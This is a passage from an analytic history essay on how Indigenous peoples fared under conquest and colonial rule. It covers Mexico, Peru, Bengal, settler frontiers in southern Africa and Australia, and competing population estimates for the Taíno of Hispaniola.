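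The siege of Tenochtitlan began in late May 1521. Spanish ships sank canoes and cut off food, and Spanish soldiers often led the assaults, but allied warriors did most of the fighting. They also filled gaps in the causeways and pulled down houses so that horses could advance. Fewer than one in twenty-five of the besiegers were Spaniards, which weakens the use of Cortés as an example of a tiny force overthrowing an empire.

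The allies' loyalty depended on how the war was going. In the excerpt *Spaniards Assault Tenochtitlan*, Cortés admits that some of them at Coyoacan, on the lakeshore, had gone over to the Mexica. When Xochimilco joined him, he called its men to an attack two days later to learn "whether they were true allies" (*Cortes Decides to Destroy Tenochtitlan*, 2004). On 30 June the Mexica won a major victory, capturing dozens of Spaniards and killing or capturing perhaps 2,000 of their allies. According to Díaz, most of the allied contingents then went home. They came back once the Spaniards had survived the next few days.

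By the end of the siege, Cortés could tell the defenders that nobody was left in the land to help them or send them food (*Cortes Tries to Take Tenochtitlan*, 2004). The city fell on 13 August.

A military history that McCaa quotes calls the victory at Tenochtitlan "more political than military". This fits the sequence of events better than Lovell's view that the city fell primarily because of smallpox. Lovell gives the epidemic too much weight, because it also struck the attackers and the Mexica then withstood a siege of eleven weeks. Even so, Cortés might not have won over so many towns if Cuitlahuac had survived smallpox.

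### The Inca state, 1532–1572

The Inca empire was already in a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Its ruler Huayna Capac died near Quito in the mid or late 1520s, and so did his chosen heir. Two other sons, Atahualpa in the north and Huascar in Cusco, then fought for the throne.

In the usual account, which PBS repeats, smallpox swept through Huayna Capac's camp. Lovell accepts that there was an early epidemic and thinks it did as much as Pizarro to deliver Cusco to the Spaniards. In *Why Blame Smallpox?*, McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez (2013) find the evidence for any smallpox in the region before 1558 "both thin and contradictory". A wide range of early sources describes Mexico's first outbreak, but the evidence for Peru is mostly brief remarks in later chronicles, and few chroniclers clearly say that smallpox killed Huayna Capac.

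Ancient DNA has confirmed that smallpox reached Inca lands. CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA* reports that researchers found the virus in two of thirteen people from a cemetery in northern Chile. Trinity College Dublin's *Ancient genomes reveal how European colonisation brought smallpox to the Americas* dates the two burials to between the late fifteenth and early seventeenth centuries, a range too wide to show whether the virus arrived before Pizarro. The cause of Huayna Capac's death therefore remains unknown.

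The case for political division does not depend on what killed the Inca ruler Huayna Capac, because the Incas had no fixed rule that the eldest son inherited, and a ruler's death from any cause could start a war. If smallpox did kill both him and his heir, disease caused the division that the Spaniards then exploited, and the two explanations overlap.

#### Cajamarca and the march to Cusco

Atahualpa's generals had just captured Huascar when Pizarro reached Cajamarca in November 1532 with his 168 men. On 16 November Atahualpa entered the town square with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed or lightly armed. The Spaniards ambushed them, killed thousands and took him prisoner without losing a man. Steel, horses and surprise decided the fight, and allies contributed almost nothing. But the civil war may have made Atahualpa overconfident, and it had certainly left him with bitter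 enemies.

While a captive of the Spaniards, Atahualpa had Huascar killed. Pizarro then executed Atahualpa in July 1533. Huascar's supporters in Cusco now saw the Spaniards as useful partners against Atahualpa's northern army, and their support made the next stage of the conquest possible.

The Huanca of the Mantaro valley, whom the Incas had conquered a few generations earlier, gave the Spaniards troops, porters and food. Their lords recorded these contributions on khipus, the knotted cords that Andean officials used for records, and submitted the accounts to a Spanish court around 1560 to claim rewards. Like the petitioners in Mexico, they had reason to overstate what they had given. The Peruvian historian Waldemar Espinoza Soriano published the documents in 1971 and argued from them that the Huanca were allies in the conquest. Atahualpa's army had massacred Cañari in southern Ecuador for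 siding with Huascar. The Cañari joined the Spanish campaign against Quito in 1534, and other Cañari fought for Spain around Cusco.

#### Manco Inca's war

Pizarro entered Cusco in November 1533 and recognised Manco, a half-brother of Atahualpa and Huascar, as ruler. Manco helped the Spaniards fight Atahualpa's remaining generals, but turned against them after they robbed and humiliated him. In the spring of 1536 he surrounded Cusco with an army that Spanish writers put at 100,000 or more.

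About 190 Spaniards held Cusco against the Inca ruler Manco's army, together with at least several hundred Cañari and other allies. Horses let the defenders break out onto open ground, and the allies guarded the Spaniards at night, found food and helped storm the fortress above the city. Some of Manco's own relatives sided with the Spaniards. Another Inca army attacked Lima, where the mother of Pizarro's Inca consort is said to have sent troops to defend him. At a cemetery near Lima that archaeologists have linked to this fighting, only a few skeletons have wounds clearly made by European weapons. More have injuries from clubs and stones, which suggests Andeans did much of the killing on both sides.

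No known epidemic decided the siege. Manco withdrew in 1537, when his farmers had to go home to plant and relief forces were approaching. He and his successors kept an independent Inca state in the forested mountains of Vilcabamba until 1572, when roughly 250 Spaniards and 2,000 Indigenous troops destroyed it. Francisco Chilche, a Cañari leader who had fought in the siege of Cusco as a young man, commanded some of the Indigenous troops. The Spaniards had the last ruler, Túpac Amaru, beheaded in Cusco, and chroniclers report that the executioner was a Cañari.

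### The East India Company in Bengal

The British brought no devastating new disease to Bengal, so their conquest of it tests the argument without that factor. Bengal was one of the richest provinces of the declining Mughal Empire, and its governor, the nawab, ruled almost independently. In 1756 the nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the English East India Company's settlement at Calcutta. The Company's commander, Robert Clive, retook it and then joined a plot against the nawab with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's generals, and the Jagat Seths, a banking family the nawab had alienated.

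At Plassey on 23 June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 soldiers, some 2,100 of them Indian, against the nawab's army of perhaps 50,000. Mir Jafar and other conspirators commanded a large part of the nawab's army and kept those troops out of the fight. Clive's artillery mattered, especially after rain soaked the enemy's gunpowder. The Company lost only about two dozen men. Mir Jafar became nawab and paid the Company and its officers enormous sums.

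Mir Jafar had expected to rule, but the Company replaced him in 1760 when he could not meet its demands. His successor, Mir Qasim, went to war against the Company. At Buxar in 1764, a Company force of about 7,000, again mostly Indian, defeated Mir Qasim and his allies in a much harder fight than Plassey. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

The Company used this money to hire more Indian soldiers, known as sepoys. Unlike the Tlaxcalans, most sepoys fought for wages under British officers, not for a lord with plans of his own. By 1857 Indian soldiers outnumbered British ones in India by at least five to one. When much of the Company's Bengal army mutinied that year, the British nearly lost northern India and recovered it with the help of other Indian troops.

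### If allies did the work, why did the Spaniards rule?

The number of allied warriors is not enough to show how much the allies mattered. Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for decades before 1519 without taking Tenochtitlan, so tens of thousands of hostile warriors were not enough on their own. The situation changed with the arrival of the Spaniards and, a year later, of smallpox. A defender of the alliance argument must also explain why the Spaniards, the smallest partner in the coalition, ended up governing the others.

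One Spanish advantage was reinforcement from overseas, and no Indigenous state had a comparable source of help. Ships had brought men to replace many of the Spaniards who died in 1520, and Pizarro asked Spanish governors as far away as Mexico for help during Manco's rebellion.

Epidemics also weakened the allies after victory. Oudijk and Restall report that allied armies were less likely to number in the tens of thousands after 1521, because of war deaths and disease. Lovell cites Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah's estimates that central Mexico's population fell from 16.8 million in 1532 to 2.7 million in 1568. Their early figures are probably too high, but a lord who had lost most of his people could no longer threaten his Spanish partners. Such a collapse was not essential, since the Company went from junior partner to ruler in Bengal in eight years without one.

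Townsend's view that Spanish technology kept the allies loyal explains why Tlaxcala made peace after testing the Spaniards in battle. It is less convincing for July 1520, when the Spaniards had just lost most of their guns and horses. By then Tlaxcala had already provoked the Mexica, and may have feared their revenge more than it trusted Spanish weapons. Once Cortés began winning again, other towns had reason to join early and share the rewards. His weapons could attract these allies by making his side look likely to win, even if they could not have beaten the Mexica alone.

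Native opposition to the Spaniards never united for long enough. *From Allies to Adversaries* (Ovando, 2024) recounts how the Kaqchikel Maya of Guatemala joined Alvarado in 1524 to defeat their neighbours, then turned on him and resisted for several years. By then they had helped to subdue peoples who might have fought beside them, and Manco made much the same mistake. Spaniards fought one another too, and *Conquistador* (Cartwright, 2022) describes fellow Europeans as the greatest threat to a conquistador's gains. A feud with his partner Diego de Almagro eventually led to Pizarro's death. But the losers in these quarrels usually wanted offices from the same king, so they seldom had a reason to help restore Native rule.

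The allies also may not have thought they were handing power to Spain. Oudijk and Restall suggest that the conquest followed an older Mesoamerican pattern, in which a victorious coalition took tribute and let local lords keep governing. Several Native communities painted their history on large cloths called lienzos. Gallup-Diaz quotes the historian Florine Asselbergs, who found that these paintings depict the Spanish alliance no differently from earlier conquests and present their makers as "conquerors and victors". That was a reasonable view in 1521, since for years afterwards Spain had only a few thousand people in Mexico and relied on Indigenous lords to govern.

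Overseas support and a divided opposition are the most general of these explanations, since both apply to Mexico, Peru and Bengal. They also suggest that choosing the stronger side in a war mattered less than what the allies could do to each other after it ended.

### Tlaxcala's bargain

Tlaxcalans later testified that Cortés had promised them a share of the spoils, control of neighbouring towns and lasting freedom from tribute. No written agreement survives, and historians disagree about how much he offered. Tlaxcala never gained control of the towns, but it did get better terms than most of Mexico. The Crown kept it out of the encomienda system after the first years, granted it a coat of arms and the title of city in 1535, and let its nobles govern through their own elected council. Some nobles received permission to carry swords and ride horses.

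Tlaxcalans went on fighting for Spain. Restall describes large numbers of them going south with the Alvarado brothers, and a 1567 letter from Tlaxcala claimed that the Tlaxcalans had supplied 20,000 soldiers for Spanish conquests. Indigenous soldiers could suffer heavy losses on these campaigns. Of 300 who went on one expedition to San Salvador, only 140 came back.

The privileges wore away gradually. From the 1530s Tlaxcala owed the Crown maize every year and had to supply workers to build the Spanish city of Puebla. Spanish ranchers moved onto its land, and their cattle ate its crops. Its council sent delegations to Spain to defend the old promises. The Crown confirmed them several times, but officials in Mexico often ignored the confirmations. In 1591 about 400 Tlaxcalan families agreed to settle the northern frontier in return for noble status and exemption from tribute. By then the Crown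 had begun to impose new taxes on Tlaxcala itself.

Allies elsewhere had less bargaining power. *Memories of Conquest* (Matthew 2012) follows the Nahua, Zapotec and Mixtec conquerors who settled at Ciudad Vieja in Guatemala, and their descendants, through the colonial period. The Crown had exempted such veterans from encomienda and forced labour in 1532, but in the 1560s they were in court asking not to pay tribute. In 1560 the council of Huejotzingo, Tlaxcala's neighbour, complained to the king that the town had joined the Spaniards without a fight and now faced taxes that would destroy it.

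Tlaxcala's alliance with the Spanish preserved its government and much of its land but did not protect its people from disease. Its population collapsed, as did the populations of the cities it had helped to defeat. The Tlaxcalan chronicler Diego Muñoz Camargo described huge losses from the new illnesses, and McCaa concludes that the Tlaxcalans suffered a catastrophic decline.

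## The case that colonial institutions and aims decided who survived

Tlaxcala kept its council and much of its land while the Spanish Crown needed its soldiers, maize and builders. Many historians generalize from bargains like this. They accept that weapons, allies and epidemics could decide who won a war, but argue that whether the defeated survived then depended on what the newcomers wanted from them and what colonial rules let the newcomers take.

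### Land or labour

Patrick Wolfe, an Australian historian, gave this argument its best-known form in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006). He distinguished colonies that lived off Indigenous labour from settler colonies, which wanted the land. A mine owner loses money when his workers die, while a sheep farmer who brings his own shepherds gains pasture when the people living on it die or leave. Wolfe wrote that settler colonies had a "logic of elimination". He did not equate this with genocide, because it could lead to massacre but also to forced removal, or to absorbing the survivors until nobody had a separate claim to the land.

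The distinction implies that a people is at greatest risk when newcomers value its land more than its labour, trade or alliance, and can kill or remove its members with little effort or loss. A people with good land may survive if it can inflict heavy losses on invaders, and a weak people may be left alone if nobody wants its territory.

*The Settler Complex* (Wolfe 2013) explains why settlers usually gave up on employing the people whose land they took. Indigenous workers died of introduced diseases, and those who wanted to escape had friends and relatives nearby. Settlers were also reluctant to depend on people whose prior claim to the land they wanted to extinguish. They often called Indigenous people lazy, but Wolfe points out that this supposed laziness vanished when they worked far from home. Planters in Queensland, Australia, shipped in Pacific Islanders, including Fijians, to avoid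 relying on local Aboriginal people, while colonists in Fiji dismissed Fijians as unfit for work and brought in South Asians.

In the southern United States, settlers took land from Native peoples and labour from Black people. The government drove about 70,000 Choctaws, Creeks, Cherokees, Seminoles and Chickasaws from their homes, and slaveholders moved hundreds of thousands of Black people into the region to grow cotton. Wolfe notes that slaveholders kept the people they owned alive, though they did not treat them kindly, and the enslaved population kept growing after the country stopped importing slaves in 1808.

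### Tribute, missions and slavery in Spanish America

Spanish America is a good place to examine the argument because the Crown intended the same laws to apply everywhere, while Native societies differed enormously. Newson argues in *Indian Population Patterns in Colonial Spanish America* that Spaniards controlled different kinds of society by different means, some far more destructive than others.

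| Society before conquest | Usual means of control | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| States and chiefdoms with intensive farming | Encomienda, then labour quotas and wage labour | Steep fall in population, then slow recovery |
| Tribes with shifting fields and few powerful leaders | Missions | Heavier losses, and many communities broke up |
| Mobile hunters, fishers and gatherers | Little control, but slavery or killing if they resisted | Severe losses, and many bands too small to continue |

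In the highlands of Mexico and the Andes, people had paid tribute and supplied workers to their own lords before the conquest. Spaniards could profit by collecting both through the same lords, without dismantling the whole society. After 1549 most holders of encomiendas could demand tribute but not labour. Officials organised labour separately through the repartimiento, which required each village to send a quota of workers for fixed periods at fixed wages.

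Tribes with small surpluses and no lords who collected tribute were not worth this trouble to most colonists, and the Crown left them to missionaries. Newson thinks the missionaries probably treated people better than encomienda holders did, yet mission populations suffered greater losses because their way of life changed completely. In the desert of Baja California, missionaries taught hunter-gatherers a kind of farming that did not suit the land, and poor diets helped disease spread. Some missions there combined survivors from as many as thirty bands. When the missionaries left, most residents went to work on estates or in towns, where they soon lost their separate identity.

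Newson's figures for Honduras and Nicaragua are hard to explain by disease alone. In the areas that Spain colonised, the Native population fell during the sixteenth century by about 96 per cent in Honduras and 97.5 per cent in Nicaragua. In uncolonised areas it may have fallen by a third or a half. More frequent contact with infected people in the colonised areas could explain some of this difference, and the figures for places outside Spanish control are especially uncertain. But slave traders had also depopulated parts of Central America.

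Newson also questions the common belief that tropical lowlands lost more people because their climate made disease worse. Malaria and yellow fever probably became established only around the mid-seventeenth century, too late to explain the early collapse. Smallpox and pneumonic plague thrive in cool, dry places, and highland people lived closer together. She accepts that unidentified tropical diseases may have contributed to lowland losses.

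The later histories of Mexico and Peru suggest that workers could gain some protection when they became scarce. In central Mexico the population fell so far that labour quotas could not meet demand, and employers had to attract workers with better pay and conditions. By the end of the colonial period, free workers in Mexican silver mines earned about eight times as much as forced ones. The Peruvian highlands lost a smaller share of their people, so officials could keep sending forced workers to the silver mines of Potosí, at one time 13,000 a year. In 1609 an observer reported that the population of the districts supplying the mines had fallen to a half or a third of its 1581 level. The native population of the central Andes began to recover only after 1750, more than a century later than in Mexico.

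Newson offers this as a partial and controversial explanation. The better conditions of free labour could keep individuals alive, but free labour also weakened Native communities, because people who moved to estates, towns and mines often married outsiders and lost touch with their villages.

Taíno society collapsed under the encomienda even though the Spaniards there wanted workers, which is hard to reconcile with any simple version of the labour argument. Newson's explanation is that employers who had workers for only a limited time had no incentive to preserve them. Demand for labour therefore protects people only if employers expect to need the same workers later and cannot easily replace them.

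Population size also complicates Newson's comparison. Small mobile groups were more likely to lose their independent communities under any form of rule, even if epidemics killed the same proportion of every group.

### Stock farmers and hunter-gatherers

Commercial stock farmers wanted a lot of land and needed few workers. In *'We are Determined to Exterminate Them'*, Adhikari (2014) compares their invasions of hunter-gatherer territory in southern Africa, Australia and North America. He concludes that sustained conflicts of this kind generally led to genocide, which he defines more strictly than the Genocide Convention does. Under his definition, the attackers must intend to physically destroy the whole group, or so much of it that it can no longer reproduce itself biologically or culturally.

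Sheep and cattle needed huge pastures, and cattle could walk to market, so distance from a port did little to slow expansion. The historian Raymond Evans estimates that Queensland's pastoral frontier advanced by up to 300 kilometres a year in the early 1860s. The animals used up water and trampled edible plants, while settlers shot the game. Hungry bands then killed livestock, and the settlers, who were scattered, frightened and often in debt, took revenge on whole communities.

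Hunter-gatherers could do little to withstand this. A single band seldom had more than ten men of fighting age, and it could not store enough food to keep an army together. The settlers had horses and guns. Women in these societies rarely had more than four children, so even a band that escaped massacre was slow to replace its losses. Adhikari accepts that disease often killed more people than settlers did, but like Jones, he thinks colonisation made epidemics worse.

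He considers the world market the main driver. Herders who produced mainly for themselves had also displaced hunter-gatherers, but these herders needed less land and often traded with the hunter-gatherers or took them on as dependants. Farmers who could sell wool or meat abroad had reason to expand as far as they could.

Adhikari's own research concerns the San, hunter-gatherers of the Cape Colony in southern Africa. In the eighteenth century, Dutch-speaking farmers known as trekboers moved their herds into San territory, and the San raided cattle and attacked farms. *The Anatomy of a South African Genocide* (2010) describes how colonists formed commandos, which were armed, mounted militias meant expressly to destroy San bands. War continued along the frontier for nearly three decades from about 1770, and in 1777 the colonial government approved the eradication of the San.

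British policy from 1798 was milder and aimed to absorb the San into colonial society. But farmers kept taking land, forcing San people to work and occasionally massacring them. They also captured San children and raised them as servants. By the end of the nineteenth century, the colony's independent San societies were gone, though San people survive, including the ≠Khomani of the Kalahari Desert.

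Racism made the killing easier to justify, but it was not the only motive. The Griqua, a mainly Khoikhoi-speaking African people, took up commercial herding in the 1810s and 1820s and then also set out to exterminate the San who raided their cattle.

Some cases in Adhikari's collection had better outcomes. Around Ghanzi, in what is now Botswana, Boer ranchers lived in semi-desert with little access to markets. They hunted and gathered food, employed San workers and learned San languages. Relations with the San were largely peaceful. In Western Australia, cattle farmers treated their Aboriginal workers harshly but depended on their labour, and Aboriginal communities had a better chance of surviving there than where farmers did not need their labour.

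Usefulness did not always save people, however, and their safety could depend more on colonisers' prejudices about them than on the work they could do. Western Australia's pearling industry also needed Aboriginal workers, but its brutality helped destroy some groups. German South West Africa, now Namibia, had an acute labour shortage after the colonial wars of 1904–08, but officials and settlers still adopted a policy of exterminating the San. German academics had described the San as incapable of civilisation. They had described the Damara, another hunter-gatherer people, as born servants, and the Damara escaped the campaign.

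### Settler mortality and modern incomes

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, argue that Europeans could not settle in large numbers where tropical diseases killed most newcomers, and tended to create extractive institutions there instead. Where more Europeans survived, they settled and set up institutions that protected their own property. Both kinds of institution outlasted colonial rule, and in this account the extractive ones still keep countries poor.

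Wealth may pay for better courts and government, so the fact that countries with secure property are richer doesn't show that secure property made them so. Acemoglu and colleagues needed an instrumental variable, something that influenced institutions but had no other connection with income today. They chose the death rates of European soldiers, bishops and sailors in the colonies between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. They first used these death rates to predict how secure property was in each country in recent times, then related the predicted security, rather than the measured security, to income.

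Suppose, using invented numbers, that each doubling of past settler mortality goes with a score one point lower for secure property today and half the income. If mortality affects income only through institutions, each extra point must double income.

The study covered 64 former colonies and rated each from 0 to 10 on how safe property was from government seizure. In the main estimate, each extra point multiplies income per person by about 2.6 (a rise of 0.94 in its natural logarithm). In the 2000 working paper, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that institutions explain roughly three-quarters of the income differences among former colonies. African countries were no poorer than others with similar institutions.

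The estimate assumes that settler mortality affects present-day income only through institutions. But the diseases that killed settlers might still make local people poorer. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that malaria and yellow fever were much less deadly to local adults. Settlers also brought schooling and business contacts, which could have made a colony richer even without better institutions.

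Albouy (2012), in a comment on *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, disputed its mortality figures. He found that the paper gave 36 of its 64 countries death rates from other countries, often on mistaken or conflicting evidence. It also combined figures for labourers, bishops and soldiers, though soldiers on campaign died at higher rates than people living quietly in the same place. Albouy argued that these choices favoured the paper's hypothesis, and that the link between mortality and secure property was not robust once he allowed for these problems.

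Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson objected in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further* (2012) that Albouy wanted to discard all of Latin America and much of Africa, almost 60 per cent of the sample, despite plenty of specific evidence about European deaths there. A post on a statistics blog, *Controversy over recently honored claims in the paper* (2024), reports that many economists still worry about the data, the weakness of the instrument and selection bias. It adds that the theory could still be right despite such flaws, but the data would also be consistent with other theories. The figure of 0.94 is therefore too unreliable to treat as a measurement, though the general claim that colonial institutions had lasting effects may well be right.

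Even a perfect version of the study would measure later prosperity, not Indigenous survival, and a country can do well on one and badly on the other. The United States, Canada and Australia have secure property and high incomes, but settlers there took most of the land from its Indigenous owners. Peru and Guatemala had extractive institutions and are much poorer, but large Indigenous populations survived. A settler's legal title to a spring or pasture could itself add to the harm by shutting out the hunter-gatherers who had used it.

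### Protective laws and the people who had to enforce them

Colonial governments sometimes tried to restrain their own people. Bartolomé de las Casas, a former encomienda holder who became a Dominican friar, spent decades telling the Spanish court about the colonists' cruelty. He and other Dominicans pressed for the New Laws, which Charles V issued in 1542. These banned the enslavement of Indians, limited forced labour and called for the regulation of tribute. They also provided that each encomienda would return to the Crown when its holder died. Newson notes that the Crown also acted to preserve its labour supply.

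Colonists in Peru rebelled in 1544 under Gonzalo Pizarro, Francisco's half-brother, and later killed the viceroy who had tried to enforce the laws. In Mexico a royal official suspended the most unpopular provisions to avoid a similar revolt. Charles repealed the rule on inheritance in 1545. The ban on slavery remained, but the Crown made exceptions. In 1608, for example, it allowed colonists in Chile to enslave Mapuche captured in war.

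Newson credits the New Laws with improving treatment enough to prevent a repeat of the Caribbean disaster on the South American mainland. This may overstate their effect, because the Peruvian coast lost nearly all its people. The mainland also had states that Spaniards could tax without destroying them. Newson herself says that uniform laws cannot explain why neighbouring regions fared so differently.

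Colonial courts could help Native communities that still held land. Few Spaniards settled in Oaxaca, in southern Mexico, during the sixteenth century, so communities there kept much of their land and later used proof of ownership to defend it in Spanish courts. In many other regions, colonists had taken the land before its owners learned to use the legal system.

Treaties often failed when settlers wanted the land that a government had promised to leave alone. The United States had recognised Cherokee territory by treaty, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority there, but the federal government still removed the Cherokee. On the Great Plains north of Texas, Native nations later earned money by leasing reservation land to cattle ranchers. The historian Tony Barta argues that this gave them some independence until farmers arrived in far greater numbers and the government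 divided reservations into private plots.

In western Canada, officials negotiated treaties that moved Plains peoples onto reserves. Hunters had nearly wiped out the buffalo by the late 1880s, and much of the reserve land was unsuitable for the farming meant to replace hunting. Hunger and disease helped cut the Plains population by half between 1870 and 1900. The legal historian Sidney Harring calls this genocide under the UN definition because the government failed, and later refused, to help people it knew were starving. There was little direct killing, which shows how little force removal could require once a people had lost its food supply. In New Zealand, by contrast, Māori could still appeal to the Treaty of Waitangi after the Crown had broken many of its promises.

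Distance made enforcement harder. The British government deplored frontier violence in southern Africa and Australia, but it had few officials there, and settlers often served as the local magistrates, jurors and militia. Settlers also gained the land while the government paid for much of the fighting, so they had less financial reason to avoid violence. Adhikari finds that colonial states generally took part in the violence to the extent that settlers controlled them. In the Bechuanaland Protectorate, where the Ghanzi ranchers lived, missionaries and later the League of Nations encouraged restraint, but those ranchers had little to gain from clearing the land of its inhabitants.

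## Whether disease or forced labour destroyed Taíno society

The Spaniards on Hispaniola depended on Taíno workers, but Taíno society collapsed anyway. Most of the collapse seems to have happened before December 1518, when the first well-documented smallpox epidemic began. Historians disagree about whether forced labour, hunger and violence were enough to cause the collapse, or whether earlier diseases killed many Taíno without leaving a clear record.

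### From gold tribute to smallpox

Late in 1493 Columbus's second expedition landed about 1,500 Europeans on Hispaniola. They soon ran short of food and took it from the Taíno. After defeating Taíno forces in 1495, Columbus demanded regular payments of gold. He expected the people of Cibao, a gold-bearing region in the interior, to pay every four lunar months. Noble David Cook's *Sickness, Starvation, and Death in Early Hispaniola* (2002) quotes Columbus's later report that they had paid nothing and that "need and hunger" had killed more than two-thirds of them.

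Nicolás de Ovando arrived as governor in 1502 with about 2,500 more colonists. His soldiers massacred Taíno leaders in Xaragua, in the west, and crushed resistance in Higüey, in the east. In 1503 the Crown approved forced labour, and Ovando divided Taíno communities among the colonists under what became the encomienda. According to Livi Bacci, about a third of the able-bodied men worked in the gold mines, for up to ten months a year.

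By one report, 60,000 Taíno remained in 1508. Officials counted fewer than 34,000 in 1510 and about 26,000 in 1514, when they redistributed workers. In 1517 three Jeronymite friars, whom the Crown had sent to govern the island, held an inquiry into how to preserve the survivors. They decided to gather the Taíno into villages of 400 to 500 people and had set up about thirty when smallpox broke out. In January 1519 the friars told the king that almost a third of the Taíno had died. A few Spaniards had fallen ill, but none had died.

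### Estimates of the population in 1492

Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah's estimate of 8 million is the highest for the island. Bartolomé de las Casas, who arrived with Ovando, gave figures between 1 and 3.5 million, but Noble David Cook does not trust them because las Casas exaggerated to protect the Taíno. History Reclaimed, a campaigning website, adds that Columbus wanted to impress investors and so had reason to describe a populous island.

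Livi Bacci estimated the island's population at contact from the number of people its crops could feed, the amount of gold Columbus expected in tribute, the number of miners needed to produce the gold that the Spaniards extracted, and the 362 caciques, or chiefs, in the 1514 count. The office of cacique was hereditary, so he assumed that about as many had governed villages twenty years earlier. If each village had 600 people, for example, the island would have had about 217,000. From these methods he reached his range of 200,000 to 300,000, and he thought a total below 100,000 or above 400,000 very unlikely. The results can be checked against one another to some extent, but several of the methods rely on Spanish records made after the decline had begun.

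### What shared DNA implies

*A genetic history of the pre-contact Caribbean* (Fernandes, Sirak and colleagues, 2020) estimated the population without using Spanish records. It analysed the genomes of 174 ancient people from the Caribbean and Venezuela, along with 89 previously published genomes.

Two people with a common ancestor may inherit the same segment of a chromosome. Chromosomes exchange pieces in each generation, which breaks these segments up, so a long shared segment usually means a recent common ancestor. People in a small population are more likely to have recent ancestors in common. In a population half as large, long shared segments would be roughly twice as common.

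Fernandes and colleagues compared X chromosomes between pairs of men. Men have only one X chromosome, which makes shared segments easier to identify in damaged DNA. They focused on segments of 12 to 20 centimorgans (a unit of genetic distance) because these come mostly from ancestors within the previous 20 generations. From the rate of sharing, they estimated an effective population size of 3,082 for Hispaniola and Puerto Rico together (95 per cent confidence interval 1,530 to 8,150).

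The number of people alive is typically three to ten times the effective size. An effective size of 3,082 therefore implies about 9,000 to 31,000 people, and ten times the upper limit of the interval is about 80,000. The Florida Museum of Natural History's *Ancient DNA retells story of Caribbean's first people* reports a range of 10,000 to 50,000 for the two islands.

Fernandes and colleagues treat their estimate of effective population size as an upper bound, because people on different islands share fewer recent ancestors than they would in a fully mixed population. But the method could also miss people, because the main Hispaniola group in the comparison came from four sites along 50 kilometres of the south-east coast. A large inland population that seldom married into these communities would have had little influence on the result.

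The estimate is also an average over many generations, and some of the people in the sample died centuries before Columbus arrived. If the population grew quickly just before 1492, the average would be too low. In *Haplotype-based inference of recent effective population size in modern and ancient DNA*, Fournier, Tsangalidou and colleagues (2023) reanalysed 71 of the Caribbean genomes with a method that allows population size to change over time. They found signs that the population grew significantly after about AD 1. A subgroup from the south-east coast appeared to shrink more recently, though isolation or divisions within the population could produce the same pattern.

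The lower DNA figures are very hard to reconcile with the Spanish counts. If 30,000 people lived on the two islands together in 1492, the population would hardly have declined by 1514, when the Spanish counted 26,000 on Hispaniola alone. Captives from other islands may have inflated the 1514 count, but probably not by enough to explain the discrepancy. Livi Bacci's range fits the counts more easily, but it implies an actual population at least 25 times the highest effective size in the DNA study's confidence interval. That ratio is well above the usual one, so at least one of the two estimates must be seriously wrong.

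### How the starting figure changes the cause

The table assumes that 26,000 Taíno were alive in 1514 and 3,000 after the smallpox epidemic. The last column attributes every loss after 1514 to smallpox, so it gives an upper limit on the epidemic's contribution to the decline.

| Population in 1492 | Fall by 1514 | Average fall per year | Largest share of the total loss due to smallpox in 1518–19 |
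|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million (Sherburne Cook and Borah) | 99.7% | 23% | 0.3% |
| 250,000 (middle of Livi Bacci's range) | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 80,000 (near the DNA study's upper limit) | 68% | 5% | 30% |
| 50,000 (top of the museum's range) | 48% | 3% | 49% |

The two DNA figures cover Puerto Rico as well, so they overstate Hispaniola's early losses.

If the starting population was 8 million, its decline is hard to explain without unrecorded epidemics before the smallpox of 1518–19. The DNA result supports a low starting figure, which weakens the case for enormous unrecorded epidemics because the decline can be explained without them. It also strengthens the case that the 1518–19 smallpox mattered, because deaths from it would make up a larger share of the total loss.

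### Livi Bacci on mining, families and births

Livi Bacci uses a simple model to show how heavy the colonists' demands could have been. He supposes that 150,000 Taíno were alive in 1502, each producing just enough food for one person, and that 3,000 Europeans each consumed three times as much as a Taíno. In the model, about 9,000 Taíno grow food for the Europeans, 12,000 work in the mines, and another 12,000 grow food for the miners. He calculates that these demands absorb the equivalent of 36 per cent of the food the remaining Taíno need. With ten times as many Taíno, the burden would be only about 3 per cent.

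The 36 per cent figure is too high because it counts some food twice, adding what the supporting farmers ate to what they grew for others. On Livi Bacci's own assumptions, the island would have produced enough food for 138,000 people after the miners stopped farming. The Europeans would have taken food for 9,000, leaving enough for 129,000 of the 150,000 Taíno, a shortage of 14 per cent. That would still have been dangerous for people used to producing little surplus, and worse if the miners had been unusually productive farmers.

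The encomienda also broke up communities. In 1514 officials divided the Taíno among 498 colonists. Thirty caciques served outside their home district, and 37 had their people split among several masters in the same district. Colonists feared losing their workers at the next distribution, so they had a reason to work them as hard as possible, which supports Newson's argument that employers have little incentive to preserve workers they expect to lose.

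Taíno men who spent most of the year at the mines had fewer children with their wives, and some Taíno women lived with Spaniards. The towns of Concepción and Puerto Plata had only about 80 Taíno women for every 100 men. Livi Bacci reports that children under 14 made up just 10 per cent of the Taíno in 1514. They would normally make up about a third of a population that was replacing itself.

This is good evidence that the Taíno were not replacing their dead, but it does not show why. High child mortality would also leave few children, and officials distributing workers may have overlooked some of the youngest. Lost births alone could not have caused the decline. If 250,000 people had no children after 1492 and died at an ordinary rate of 4 per cent a year, about 130,000 would still have been alive in 1508, more than twice the reported number. Livi Bacci's explanation therefore requires many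 extra deaths from hunger, overwork, violence and disease. He accepts that new diseases raised mortality before 1518 but doubts there were large epidemics. He finds it strange that none of the friars, officials and colonists who discussed the Taíno deaths mentioned such an epidemic.

### Noble David Cook on earlier disease

Cook replies that the early records are mainly about Europeans. Many of the writers were ill themselves, and Spaniards considered childhood diseases such as smallpox and measles too ordinary to note. His most striking evidence comes from a copy of a Columbus letter that resurfaced in the 1980s. Columbus had taken several Taíno to Spain to train as interpreters. He writes that he put one of them ashore on Hispaniola in 1493 and that the others had died of smallpox "on the departure from Cádiz".

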